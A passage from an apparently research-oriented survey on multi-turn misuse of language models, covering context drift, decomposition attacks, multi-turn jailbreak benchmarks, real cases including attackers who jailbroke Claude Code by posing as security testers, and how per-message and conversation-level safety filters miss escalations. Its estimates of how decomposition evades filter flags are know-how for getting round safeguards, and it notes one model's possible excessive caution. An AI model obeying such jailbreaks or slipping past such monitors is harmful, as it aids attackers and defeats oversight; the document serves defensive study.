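Here $h$ is a classifier's estimate of how harmful the conversation turned out to be, from 0 to 1, and $s$ rewards restraint. In a benign conversation, $s$ is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes and at most 0.3 if it does. In a malicious one, $s$ is 0 if TrajSafe never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and each further intervention lowers $s$ by 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the two terms count equally, so TrajSafe cannot earn a high reward by intervening in every conversation.

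TrajSafe reduced the harmful share of malicious conversations from 86.4 to 9.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.8 percent for each of the other two models. Unnecessary refusals in benign conversations rose by less than three percentage points for each model. The best existing classifier on Llama left 29.5 percent of malicious conversations harmful and raised unnecessary refusals from 8.9 to 55.5 percent. TrajSafe also worked on scenarios from a benchmark not used in its training, though less well, leaving 15.4 percent harmful on Llama.

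The simulated users did not know about TrajSafe or try to evade it. A user trying to evade it could ask each question in a new session. Guo and colleagues list harm spread over several sessions among the problems they have not addressed. Asking users about their intent helps only if they answer honestly or give a poor excuse.

### Two real cases

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fuel and fireworks outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the contents exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Chat logs described in The Star's *When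 chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) show he also asked how much of an explosive material he could legally buy, where he could get supplies on his route, and which phones required no personal details. The local sheriff, quoted by MPR News (2025), said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

Several of these questions would be unremarkable from a hunter or a tourist, but together they describe a plan. The case therefore looks like information aggregation, though the public evidence doesn't establish that it was. Livelsberger also asked what was needed to set the material off, which might deserve scrutiny on its own. The reports also don't establish whether ChatGPT would have refused an open request for help with an attack, or whether he could have done the same thing without ChatGPT.

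OpenAI learned of his use of ChatGPT only after the explosion, when one of its investigators looked him up. The company later set up an automated system that alerts staff when a user's activity seems to be growing more dangerous. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told the New York Times that a threat is in some ways easier to judge from a chatbot conversation than from a search query, because the conversation contains much more information. He added that novelists and researchers can produce conversations that look just as alarming.

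In the second case, the model did far more work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state-sponsored group it detected. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and breached a handful. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude and collected the results across sessions. Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation."

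The attackers also lied to Claude, posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and saying that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic's summary describes this as jailbreaking. The lie mattered because searching a company's network for weaknesses is a normal service if the company has asked for it, but a crime otherwise. Without that permission, many of the tasks would have been objectionable even individually. Because the campaign combined decomposition with deception, it can't show how far the attackers would have got with decomposition alone.

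Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the attackers' tactical work, at a pace no human team could match, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers relied mostly on standard, openly available security tools, so they seem to have gained labour and speed more than secret knowledge. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results and lost some of the time they had saved.

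### Whether a web search would do as well

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet." In a longer version of the statement, in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI added that ChatGPT had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The point about public information is a serious objection to much of the research on aggregation, because if an attacker could have found each answer with a search engine, the model may have added only convenience.

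The objection is strongest against decomposition. An attacker who splits a task has already worked out, perhaps with a weak model's help, which smaller questions to ask. These tend to be general and innocent, so the answers are easy to look up. BSD compares the weak model with and without a strong model's answers. To address the objection directly, it would also need to test the weak model with a search engine. If that combination did as well, the strong model would be adding nothing beyond what a search provides.

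The best evidence that models offer more than a search comes from a study of human novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use the internet but no AI, not even the AI summaries in search results. The other could also use several models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second group was 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Of the participants, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty in getting information with possible dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards.

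A search engine finds pages, but a novice still has to recognise the relevant one, understand it and notice when two sources disagree. A model can do much of this in one reply and then answer follow-up questions. On three of four benchmarks, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people split up their requests, so the result applies to help from models generally. If users got most of that help by asking openly, the result is little evidence of how useful a model would be to someone limited to innocent fragments of a request. The study was also fairly small, with 57 participants, who did the tasks on a computer. Correctly answering a question about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying out the procedure, which may take practice and equipment that an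 answer can't provide.

The objection is much weaker when the model carries out the task itself. A search engine can find explanations of how companies store their records, but it can't alter records in a database, as the agents in DecompBench did. It also couldn't have run dozens of intrusions at once for the group that used Claude Code. In such cases the relevant comparison is with another agent, perhaps an open-weight one without safeguards, and the uplift depends on how much worse that agent would have done.

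## Experiments that tell the two mechanisms apart

The staged conversations of Guo and colleagues produced many harmful answers but could not show which mechanism was responsible. An experimenter with a transcript that ended badly can investigate this with four checks:

1. Ask the final question in a new conversation (the fresh-context test).
2. Grade each answer alone, without showing the judge the rest of the conversation.
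3. Grade all the answers together, against the goal the user was pursuing.
4. Ask every question in a separate conversation, then grade the new answers together.

Removing the conversation history should eliminate context drift. Information aggregation should persist even when each question is asked in a separate conversation, because the user combines the answers. Each test needs many runs because a model's answers vary.

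### Three invented cases

Two of the cases below are earlier examples, the man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages and the burglar who wants to know when a house will be empty. In the third, a man is trying to find his former wife, who has moved away without telling him where. In one long conversation, he asks which towns in the region have trams and which local schools have green uniforms, because her photographs show both. He tells the model how much he misses his children. Then he asks it to work out her street from the view in one of the photographs, a request it would normally refuse.

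All the numbers are invented, and each is out of 100 runs.

| Result | Girlfriend's messages | Empty house | Former wife's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the final question, with the history | 72 | 99 | 64 |
| Model answers the final question in a new conversation | 3 | 99 | 8 |
| Judge objects to at least one answer alone | 72 | 0 | 64 |
| Judge objects to the answers together | 72 | 96 | 73 |
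| Judge objects to the answers together, each question asked separately | 3 | 96 | 31 |

In the girlfriend case, removing the history cuts the failures from 72 to 3, so nearly all of them come from context drift. The other three are ordinary failures to refuse, which would have happened without the earlier conversation.

Removing the conversation history makes no difference in the empty-house case. The judge accepts each answer on its own. It objects to almost every set of answers, but only if the experimenter has told it what the burglar wants and what he heard from the neighbour. A judge with only the transcript would probably accept all 100 sets.

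Both mechanisms contribute to the failures in the case of the former wife. With the history, the model names the street in 64 of 100 runs. In a quarter of the other 36, its answers about trams and schools narrow the search enough for the judge to object, which brings the total to 73 failures. With separate conversations, the model names the street in only eight runs, but the judge objects to a quarter of the other 92, for a total of 31. Removing the history therefore prevents 42 failures. Eliminating context drift entirely would still leave the other 31, of which 23 come from information aggregation and eight are ordinary failures to refuse.

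### Questions that don't stand alone

The fresh-context test works well in the girlfriend case because the man ends by repeating his first question in full. But *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify messages from real multi-turn conversations and found that only 36.4 percent were self-contained. The burglar's question about the last train back on Saturday, for example, means little to a model that doesn't know which town he has in mind.

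In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how much this matters by having a model answer the last message of 180 real conversations both with and without the earlier messages. When the conversations were weighted to match the larger collections they came from, 44.7 percent of the answer pairs differed enough to change what the user would do. Tannenbaum had excluded dangerous topics, so these differences are little evidence about safety training. Some may also be due to chance, because the model wrote only one answer per condition. Still, a changed answer in a new conversation is weak evidence of drift if the question has lost its meaning without the earlier messages.

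The experimenter therefore has to rewrite the question, and can easily get this wrong. Adding a summary of up to 160 words to the last message reduced Tannenbaum's figure to 30.8 percent. In a safety test, a summary that repeats the user's justifications would bring back some of the influence that the test is meant to remove. A summary that states the user's aim more openly than the user did could cause a refusal by itself, which the experimenter might mistake for evidence of drift. It seems safest to fill in only the missing names and references, and to ask the rewritten question in the original conversation too, so that both conditions use the same words.

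Asking the questions in separate conversations raises a similar problem, because later questions often depend on earlier answers. The experimenter can copy the necessary facts into each new question, as a real attacker would.

### Repeated attempts

In the experiment by Jindal and colleagues, additional chances to fail could account for what looked like context drift. If a model fails on each try with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tries is

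$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each try independently has a 3 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 14 percent after five tries, 26 percent after ten and 46 percent after twenty. This cumulative rate rises with each try even if refusals never weaken.

The relevant quantity for drift is the rate per turn. Statisticians who study survival call one version of it the hazard, the chance of failing at turn $t$ among conversations that have not failed yet:

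$$h_t = P(\text{failure at turn } t \mid \text{no failure before } t).$$

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this measure for the step at which an agent ends its task. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots the share of dialogues that are still free of unsafe answers at each of ten turns. That curve falls for any model that ever fails. If a constant 3 percent of the surviving dialogues failed at each turn, 74 percent would survive all ten. Drift would appear as a rising hazard, with a growing share of the surviving dialogues failing at each turn.

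Even the hazard can be misleading, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when success rates vary between prompts, the average over many attempts no longer follows the simple formula. Suppose a model never answers half of a set of harmful requests and answers the other half 6 percent of the time, for an average of 3 percent. Someone who tries 20 requests drawn at random has a 46 percent chance of at least one answer. Someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 20 times has only a 35 percent chance, because half the time they pick a request the model never answers. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these two ways of sampling as separate cases for the same reason.

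In this example, the hazard for repeated requests falls from 3 percent on the first try to 1.4 percent on the twentieth, even though the model has not become safer. It falls because the requests that easily get an unsafe answer drop out early, leaving mostly those that the model never answers. The same process could hide real drift, because the hazard for the whole group could stay flat even if each request became easier with every turn. Salmani and Lewis avoided this problem by continuing conversations after the first unsafe answer, but later failures in those conversations may be consequences of the first one.

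Comparisons between single prompts and conversations need the same care. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. If a conversation allows 20 attempts, a fair test would also ask the question 20 times in new conversations. If both methods produce at least one failure 46 percent of the time, there is no sign of drift. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt each and still found more failures in conversations than with single prompts, but the prompts also differed.

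### What matching the attempts changes

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the success of five multi-turn jailbreaks depends on the number of attempts. They ran each attack on 159 harmful requests, first with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the model. Then they allowed at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and did not let the attacker start again after a failure. The table gives success rates against GPT-5. The first two columns use each attack's own judge, while the last counts a success only when three different judges agree.

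| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | At most 10 | At most 10, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The success rates of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker fell by 20 to 35 percentage points when the limit was ten interactions instead of 50. All three normally go back or start again with a different approach when the model refuses, so searching through many possible conversations accounted for much of their original success. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, did about as well with ten interactions as with 50.

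The choice of judge mattered just as much. The success rate of Foot-in-the-Door, which tries to build on small concessions, barely dropped under the lower limit but fell from 65.4 to 7.6 percent when all three judges had to agree. Chain of Attack had the highest success rate in the first column but came third in the last. A comparison between a conversation and a fresh-context test therefore needs to use the same judge and the same number of attempts for both.

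Crescendo's stability fits an explanation based on context drift but does not establish it. *MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn attacks with one another but not with a single prompt that the attacker can retry ten times. The lower limit also reduced the possible length of a conversation along with the number of retries and restarts, so some of the drop in success may have come from cutting off conversations that needed more turns.

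### Keeping the request and changing the history

A more direct way to test the effect of history is to keep the last request fixed and edit the conversation before it. The experiments with neutral replies used this method to test whether models follow instructions. For safety, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* found that shuffling or shortening the earlier conversation made models less likely to comply with the same final request.

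The most informative recent experiment of this kind is about accidents involving well-meaning users. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) has 195 conversations about everyday tasks, with photographs, in which something earlier makes a routine request dangerous. In one, a user has cut raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it. The board looks empty in the latest photograph, but nobody has said that it is clean.

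For 60 of these conversations, the researchers made a second version by changing one earlier message to remove the danger. In a case about a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, for example, the user's vehicle is 2.26 metres tall in the original and 2.00 metres tall in the second version. The final request, the pictures and the model's earlier replies were the same in both. Four models answered each version three times, and a judge recorded whether they supported going ahead as planned.

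| Model | Went ahead, danger present | Went ahead, danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

Changing one fact moved the rates by 64 to 72 percentage points. Earlier replies written for one version might have given the model a hint, but the difference was still 57 to 66 points in the half of the pairs where those replies were only neutral acknowledgements. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the answers, including its own. This might have shifted its scores somewhat, but it could hardly explain such large differences in all four models.

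Deng and colleagues chose cases in which the last request looks harmless and only the earlier turns reveal the danger, so the history makes the models safer. They compared two histories and did not test the request with no history, but a model asked in a new conversation whether to go ahead would presumably have little reason to object. The model would then look less safe in a fresh-context test than with its history. This is the opposite of context drift, so the direction of a change matters as much as its size.

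It also matters whether the change was appropriate. When the danger disappears, a model should stop objecting, and Claude Opus 5.5's failure to go ahead in about a quarter of the cleared cases may partly reflect excessive caution. Context can also make a harmful-sounding request acceptable. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) draws on CASE-Bench, a set of 450 such requests, each paired with one context that makes it acceptable and one that doesn't. Twenty-one people labelled each pairing. The paper excluded only four of the 45 categories, either because people considered every request unsafe in any context or because context made little difference to their judgments. A fall in refusals can therefore meet the definition of context drift without being a safety failure, so experimenters need to judge what the history justified.

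Deng and colleagues also tested whether spreading the information over several turns was itself a problem. They merged all the user's messages and pictures into one long message and gave it to 16 models. The average share of cases handled safely fell only slightly, from 57.4 to 56.2 percent, although individual models lost up to 10.8 points or gained up to 6.5. Two effects of merging could have cancelled out. It should have raised scores by leaving only one reply to judge, since a single unsafe reply among three or four was enough to fail the original version. But it also removed any warnings the model had given along the way, which might have helped it later.

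Editing the history can also show which part of it is responsible. Huang and colleagues compared answers given with the complete history, one-sentence summaries of the model's replies, only the last exchange, only the user's messages, and no history. They measured the quality of ordinary answers, so we should not expect the same results for refusals, but the design would work there too. If a model started refusing again once its own replies were removed, its earlier concessions would be the likely cause. If it kept complying until the user's messages were also removed, the user's arguments would be a better explanation.

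### Fragments whose purpose the model must infer

Some attacks put all the pieces of a harmful request into one context and leave the model to assemble them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on such attacks. The researchers had another model split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They then asked, in neutral terms, only for a description of the procedure that the fragments implied. They presented the fragments alone in some versions and scattered them through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books in others. For comparison, they also inserted the original request word for word.

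When the request appeared outright, the models answered safely 100 percent of the time without the books and 95 percent of the time in the longest version. When they had to infer the request, they averaged 55 percent without the books and 42 percent in the longest version. In that longest version, GPT-5.2 answered safely 75 to 82 percent of the time, depending on how the pieces fitted together, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 2 to 14 percent of the time.

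"Safe" here covers every answer that the judge did not give the highest score for harm, so a model that was merely confused by the fragments would count as safe. To see how often that might happen, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless goals split up in the same way, and it reconstructed 95 to 100 percent of them. Most of its safe answers to the harmful versions were therefore probably refusals, or at least deliberate restraint.

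The model's reasoning suggests that it often complied in the other cases because it put the pieces together without recognising the result as harmful. GPT-OSS-20B did this 72.7 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of context and little reasoning. With the most reasoning, that figure fell to 13 percent, and the share of safe answers rose from 7 to 76 percent. More reasoning also helped the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but in the longest contexts it still gave unsafe answers more than a third of the time.

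As with the attacks that scatter a harmful question through computer code, this is not pure information aggregation, because a single answer contains the whole harmful procedure. It is not pure context drift either, because most of these models still refuse the harmful request when it appears openly in the same text, so the context has not made them much more willing to answer it. And without the fragments, the neutral question contains nothing to refuse.

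As with the girlfriend's messages, the four checks would still produce an objectionable answer with the context and none without it. Telling the two mechanisms apart takes one more test, in which the experimenter keeps the context and states the aim openly. The man in the girlfriend case did this at the end of his conversation, and the model answered him, so its refusals had weakened. If a model instead refuses once the aim is explicit, its problem was that it had not recognised what it was helping with. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have had both problems. Its answers to openly stated requests were safe 100 percent of the time without the books, but only 55 percent of the time with 64,000 tokens of text around the requests.

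## Filters that judge one message at a time

A per-turn filter receives one message without the rest of the conversation. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the model's answer. The filter gives the message a score, usually between 0 and 1, and blocks any message that scores above the operator's threshold.

Much of the published evidence concerns Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier from Meta that compares a message with a list of unsafe content categories. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers who need a score can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe". According to *TRACE* (2026), the classifier as released scores individual messages. It can also read a whole conversation.

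*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which had separate filters for inputs and outputs. After every token, the output filter estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer once the estimate crossed a threshold. It had to stop harmful answers early because the system couldn't take back text the user had already seen. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one tester's apparent success depended on this error. The input filter also looked for attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output filter couldn't judge an answer written in such a code.

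With an improved version of these filters, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, up from 14 percent without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version refused far more harmless requests.

Every threshold fixes both the recall and the false-positive rate, a pair that *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the operating point. Operators have to choose the threshold using sample messages, and a poor sample can lead to a bad choice. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe, a detector that measures how a model's weights would change if developers trained it to comply with a message. Reading three user messages at a time, with a threshold chosen on synthetic chats, GradSafe flagged 9 percent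 of the harmless synthetic chats and 91 percent of 2,000 real conversations.

### Drift that ends in an openly harmful answer

Conversation history can't affect a filter that receives only one message at a time. In the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the same harmful answer looked more benign in the model's activations as more of the conversation came before it. An output filter that receives only the answer gives it the same score at message 60 as at message 1. The man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages ends by repeating his first question almost word for word, so an input filter that would catch the first question should also catch the last, even after thirty messages about trust.

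A filter that judges one message at a time works only if a message is openly harmful by itself. An output filter can detect an answer that explains how to read a girlfriend's messages without her knowledge. If the answer doesn't mention her and only explains how to open a messaging account on a second device, it looks like ordinary technical support. The user's last request can be just as uninformative, because a filter can't judge "now write that out in full" without the earlier messages that show what "that" refers to.

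In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how early in an escalation a filter would react. They used two small classifiers, LightGBM and a support vector machine (SVM), which score a message by the words or letter sequences in it, and built 500 conversations of five user messages each. The first message was an academic question. The next three narrowed it, added a fictional setting and asked for more detail. The last was a harmful prompt copied from an existing collection.

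LightGBM flagged all 500 conversations, at least half of them by the second message. The SVM flagged 96 percent, but in 71 percent of the conversations it flagged only the last message. An attacker who stopped one message earlier would have escaped detection in those conversations.

Majhi and colleagues warn that LightGBM's perfect result is partly an artefact of the fixed templates used for the first four messages. They also included no harmless conversations with similar openings. LightGBM may have flagged conversations merely because they contained academic questions about sensitive subjects. If so, many of its early flags would be false alarms in real use.

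The last message was also unusually easy to catch because it came from the same prompt collections the classifiers were trained on. When Majhi and colleagues trained and tested LightGBM on prompts from the same collections, its recall was 96 percent, but it fell to 26 percent when they trained it on four collections and tested it on five others.

### Why input filters miss real escalations

Sheta and colleagues used escalations without a template. An attacker model ran Crescendo, the jailbreak that builds on the target model's own replies, against Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded 149 times. The researchers then used Llama Guard 3 to score each user message separately, without the target's replies, and gave each conversation the highest score among its messages. They scored the 2,000 real conversations the same way for comparison.

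Llama Guard's AUC was 0.14, far worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing. It gave a randomly chosen ordinary conversation a higher harm score than a randomly chosen successful attack about 86 percent of the time. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of the ordinary conversations, it caught none of the attacks. GradSafe, which also judges one message at a time, had an AUC of 0.81 on multi-turn jailbreaks written by people but only 0.50 on the Crescendo attacks.

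Sheta and colleagues found that in the successful attacks, the user mostly asked neutral, formal questions and rarely stated the final request. The harmful content was typically in the model's answers. Real users, by contrast, wrote emotional or provocative messages, and some of the supposedly ordinary conversations contained jailbreak templates.

Differences in conversation length may also have lowered the AUC. Half of the attacks had three user messages or fewer, while nearly two thirds of the ordinary conversations had at least four. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. But the AUC was still only 0.19 when Llama Guard scored all the user's messages as a single text, so the number of chances is unlikely to be the main explanation.

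The result provides little evidence of how well Llama Guard works as an output filter, because the researchers deliberately withheld the answers it would normally check. A scoring model identified the 149 successes by reading those answers, so an output filter would have had something to detect, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the answers Llama Guard would have flagged.

### Fragments that look harmless

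In pure information aggregation, an output filter has nothing to detect either. The burglar may ask when the last train leaves on Saturday in exactly the same words as a chess parent, and the model may give both the same reply. A filter that sees only those words must give both exchanges the same scores, so at any threshold it blocks both people or neither.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which introduced BSD, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on less extreme cases. They took dangerous questions that frontier models refuse and WMDP questions that the same models answer, and turned both sets into jailbreak prompts and decomposed sub-questions. They labeled a prompt unsafe if it came from a refused question and safe if it came from an answered one, then measured how well Llama Guard ranked the unsafe prompts above the safe ones.

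| Prompts | AUC as released | AUC after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Decomposed questions | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Even the 0.71 is modest, but it seems typical of the released filter on difficult prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.73 for the filter on four other benchmarks. On decomposed questions, the filter did only slightly better than guessing.

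For the second column, Brown and colleagues gave the defender 20 percent of the prompts to train on. The same attacker model wrote both the training and test prompts, an advantage a real provider would rarely have. Training helped slightly more with jailbreaks than with decomposed questions, so the gap between them grew from 0.11 to 0.13.

The labels make it hard to tell how much these figures reflect aggregation alone. A sub-question was labeled unsafe because of the question it came from, even if its own text was harmless, so a perfect score could require the filter to flag harmless text. Other sub-questions were evidently not harmless on their own, since GPT-5 answered only 48 percent of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42 percent. Detecting those may account for some of Llama Guard's score. If every sub-question had been acceptable alone, the AUC might well have been closer to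 0.5. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting a question into more parts made a model's activations on those parts more similar to its activations on harmless questions.

### How often an attack triggers the filter

Glukhov and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the filter in their experiment, and it checked both the questions to the larger model and its answers. Each attack usually involved about six interactions. The table gives the average number of flags per attack for decomposition and for PAIR, the single-prompt jailbreak.

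| Attacker model | Method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Decomposition | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Decomposition set off fewer flags in every comparison. As the attacker model, Llama 8B triggered the filter much less often than Mistral 7B with either method. When Llama 8B split up the biology questions, it set off one flag in roughly 33 attacks. If a provider suspended accounts after three flags, an attacker using Llama 8B this way could expect to complete about 100 attacks before being suspended, compared with about nine using Mistral 7B.

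Llama 8B also gained less from the biology answers, 0.59 on the leakage measure compared with Mistral's 0.95. Its milder questions may have drawn less useful answers, though the two models also differ in other ways. Either way, the low flag counts don't mean the attacks failed.

### False alarms over a long conversation

When a filter checks every message, false alarms accumulate over a conversation just as a model's failures accumulate over repeated attempts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per message and independent errors, about 4.9 percent of harmless 50-message conversations contain at least one false alarm. The table gives this share for several false-positive rates and conversation lengths.

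| False-positive rate per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

To keep false alarms to 1 percent of harmless 50-message conversations, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 5,000. The small classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested had much higher error rates. LightGBM wrongly flagged 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, about 71 percent of harmless 50-message conversations would have at least one false alarm. Those prompts came from jailbreak collections, so the rate on everyday messages could be quite different.

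Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses all afternoon may set off a filter ten times, while someone planning a holiday never does. This clustering reduces the share of conversations with a false alarm, but not the total number of false alarms. Fewer people are affected, but they are interrupted repeatedly because of their work or interests.

Qiu and Li measured the effect on whole conversations, counting a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged any of the user's messages. When their own detector judged each message alone, it blocked 51 percent of the harmless conversations and missed 6 percent of the harmful ones. A second classifier blocked every conversation, harmful or not. When their detector also received the user's earlier messages, it blocked 22 percent of the harmless conversations.

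These rates are much higher than a provider should expect on ordinary traffic. The attacks in the test replaced words according to a code, and nearly half of the harmless conversations deliberately included harmful or toxic vocabulary. Qiu and Li also chose the thresholds using complete prompts but applied them to single turns, and a threshold that works on complete requests may work badly on pieces of a conversation.

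### What a lower threshold would block

An operator can catch more decomposed questions by lowering the filter's threshold, but the filter will then also block a larger share of safe questions. The AUCs that Brown and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of that share. If the scores of safe and unsafe sub-questions follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines how far apart the curves are, and so what share of safe questions the filter must block to reach a given recall.

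| Recall on unsafe sub-questions | Safe ones blocked, as released | Safe ones blocked, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 16% |
| 80% | 69% | 44% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these are only illustrations. Even in the most favourable case in the table, a biology student who asked 20 questions like the safe ones would have about three blocked, while half of the attacker's sub-questions would still get through. The attacker can also reword a blocked question and try again. The safe questions in the test were about the same dangerous subjects as the unsafe ones, so a threshold this low would probably block far fewer questions about cooking or holidays. The wrongly blocked questions would come mainly from people who study or work in sensitive fields.

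*TwinGate* (2026) similarly argues that filters without conversational context can flag legitimate technical or creative requests as dangerous. A programmer who asks how a piece of malware hides itself may be trying to remove it, and a novelist may need a convincing threat for a kidnapper's letter. Earlier messages could make the purpose clear, but the filter doesn't see them.

Better training can prevent some of these mistakes. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a filter without task-specific training flagged 85 of 238 harmless queries, and sensitive words kept its scores high even when the user was only asking for information. The paper's trained filter flagged one of those harmless queries and also missed fewer harmful ones.

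That filter had learned to distinguish a question about wrongdoing from an attempt at it, a difference that often shows in the text of a message. But no amount of training would let a filter identify a burglar from the question about the last train alone. It would need more information, such as his other questions, so Brown and colleagues also tested a detector that keeps a buffer of each user's most suspicious messages.

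## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A classifier that receives the earlier messages can identify what "now write that out in full" refers to. It can also assess the burglar's question about the last train alongside his other questions, provided he asked them in the same conversation. But it still has to turn many messages into one judgement, and designers have approached this in very different ways.

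### Ways to combine the messages

The most direct design is to give a language model the full transcript and have it output a verdict. Llama Guard can work this way, and so can Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight classifiers from Alibaba. The computation required rises steeply with length, because the model compares every token with every other token. A transcript of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which makes about 37.7 million pairs at every layer.

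In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these comparisons by encoding each message separately. A small language model turns each message into a summary of 768 numbers, which requires comparing only about 1.6 million pairs for the same 24 messages. A second network then compares the summaries, using each message's position and author, and can look back at individual words in any message. A plain average of the summaries would give one harmful message little weight among twenty harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the second network with such an average, recall fell from 92.1 to 75.6 percent and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8 to 4.6 percent.

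Shortening the transcript also saves computation. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) discards the model's answers and puts the user's messages in a list, which shrinks a typical test conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173. Qwen3Guard caught 93.8 percent of attacks after training on these lists, compared with 54.9 percent after training on full conversations. Llama Guard did worse with lists, catching 24.1 percent compared with 75.1 percent after training on full conversations. Qwen3Guard's result also depended on the list format. It caught only 33.6 percent when the messages were numbered instead of hyphenated, so the 93.8 percent figure may be a poor guide to how well the method would work elsewhere. Discarding the answers also removes important evidence, since the harmful content in Sheta and colleagues' Crescendo attacks was typically in what the model wrote.

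The model that answers the user can also assess the conversation. *TRACE* describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that writes an assessment before each reply, listing signs of manipulation and rating both an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's aims. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, an average of 14.5 percent of attempts succeeded against this model, compared with 31.4 percent against the best alternative defence and 74.9 percent with no defence.

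### Adding up scores from single messages

The approach that takes the least compute scores each message separately and combines the scores with a formula. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) presents such a formula for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a model and have to make decisions without calling another model. The proxy searches each user message for phrases in several categories, each with a weight. For example, a claim that an administrator has given permission has a weight of 0.3, and an attempt to give the model a new role has a weight of 0.5. The message's score $s_i$ is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

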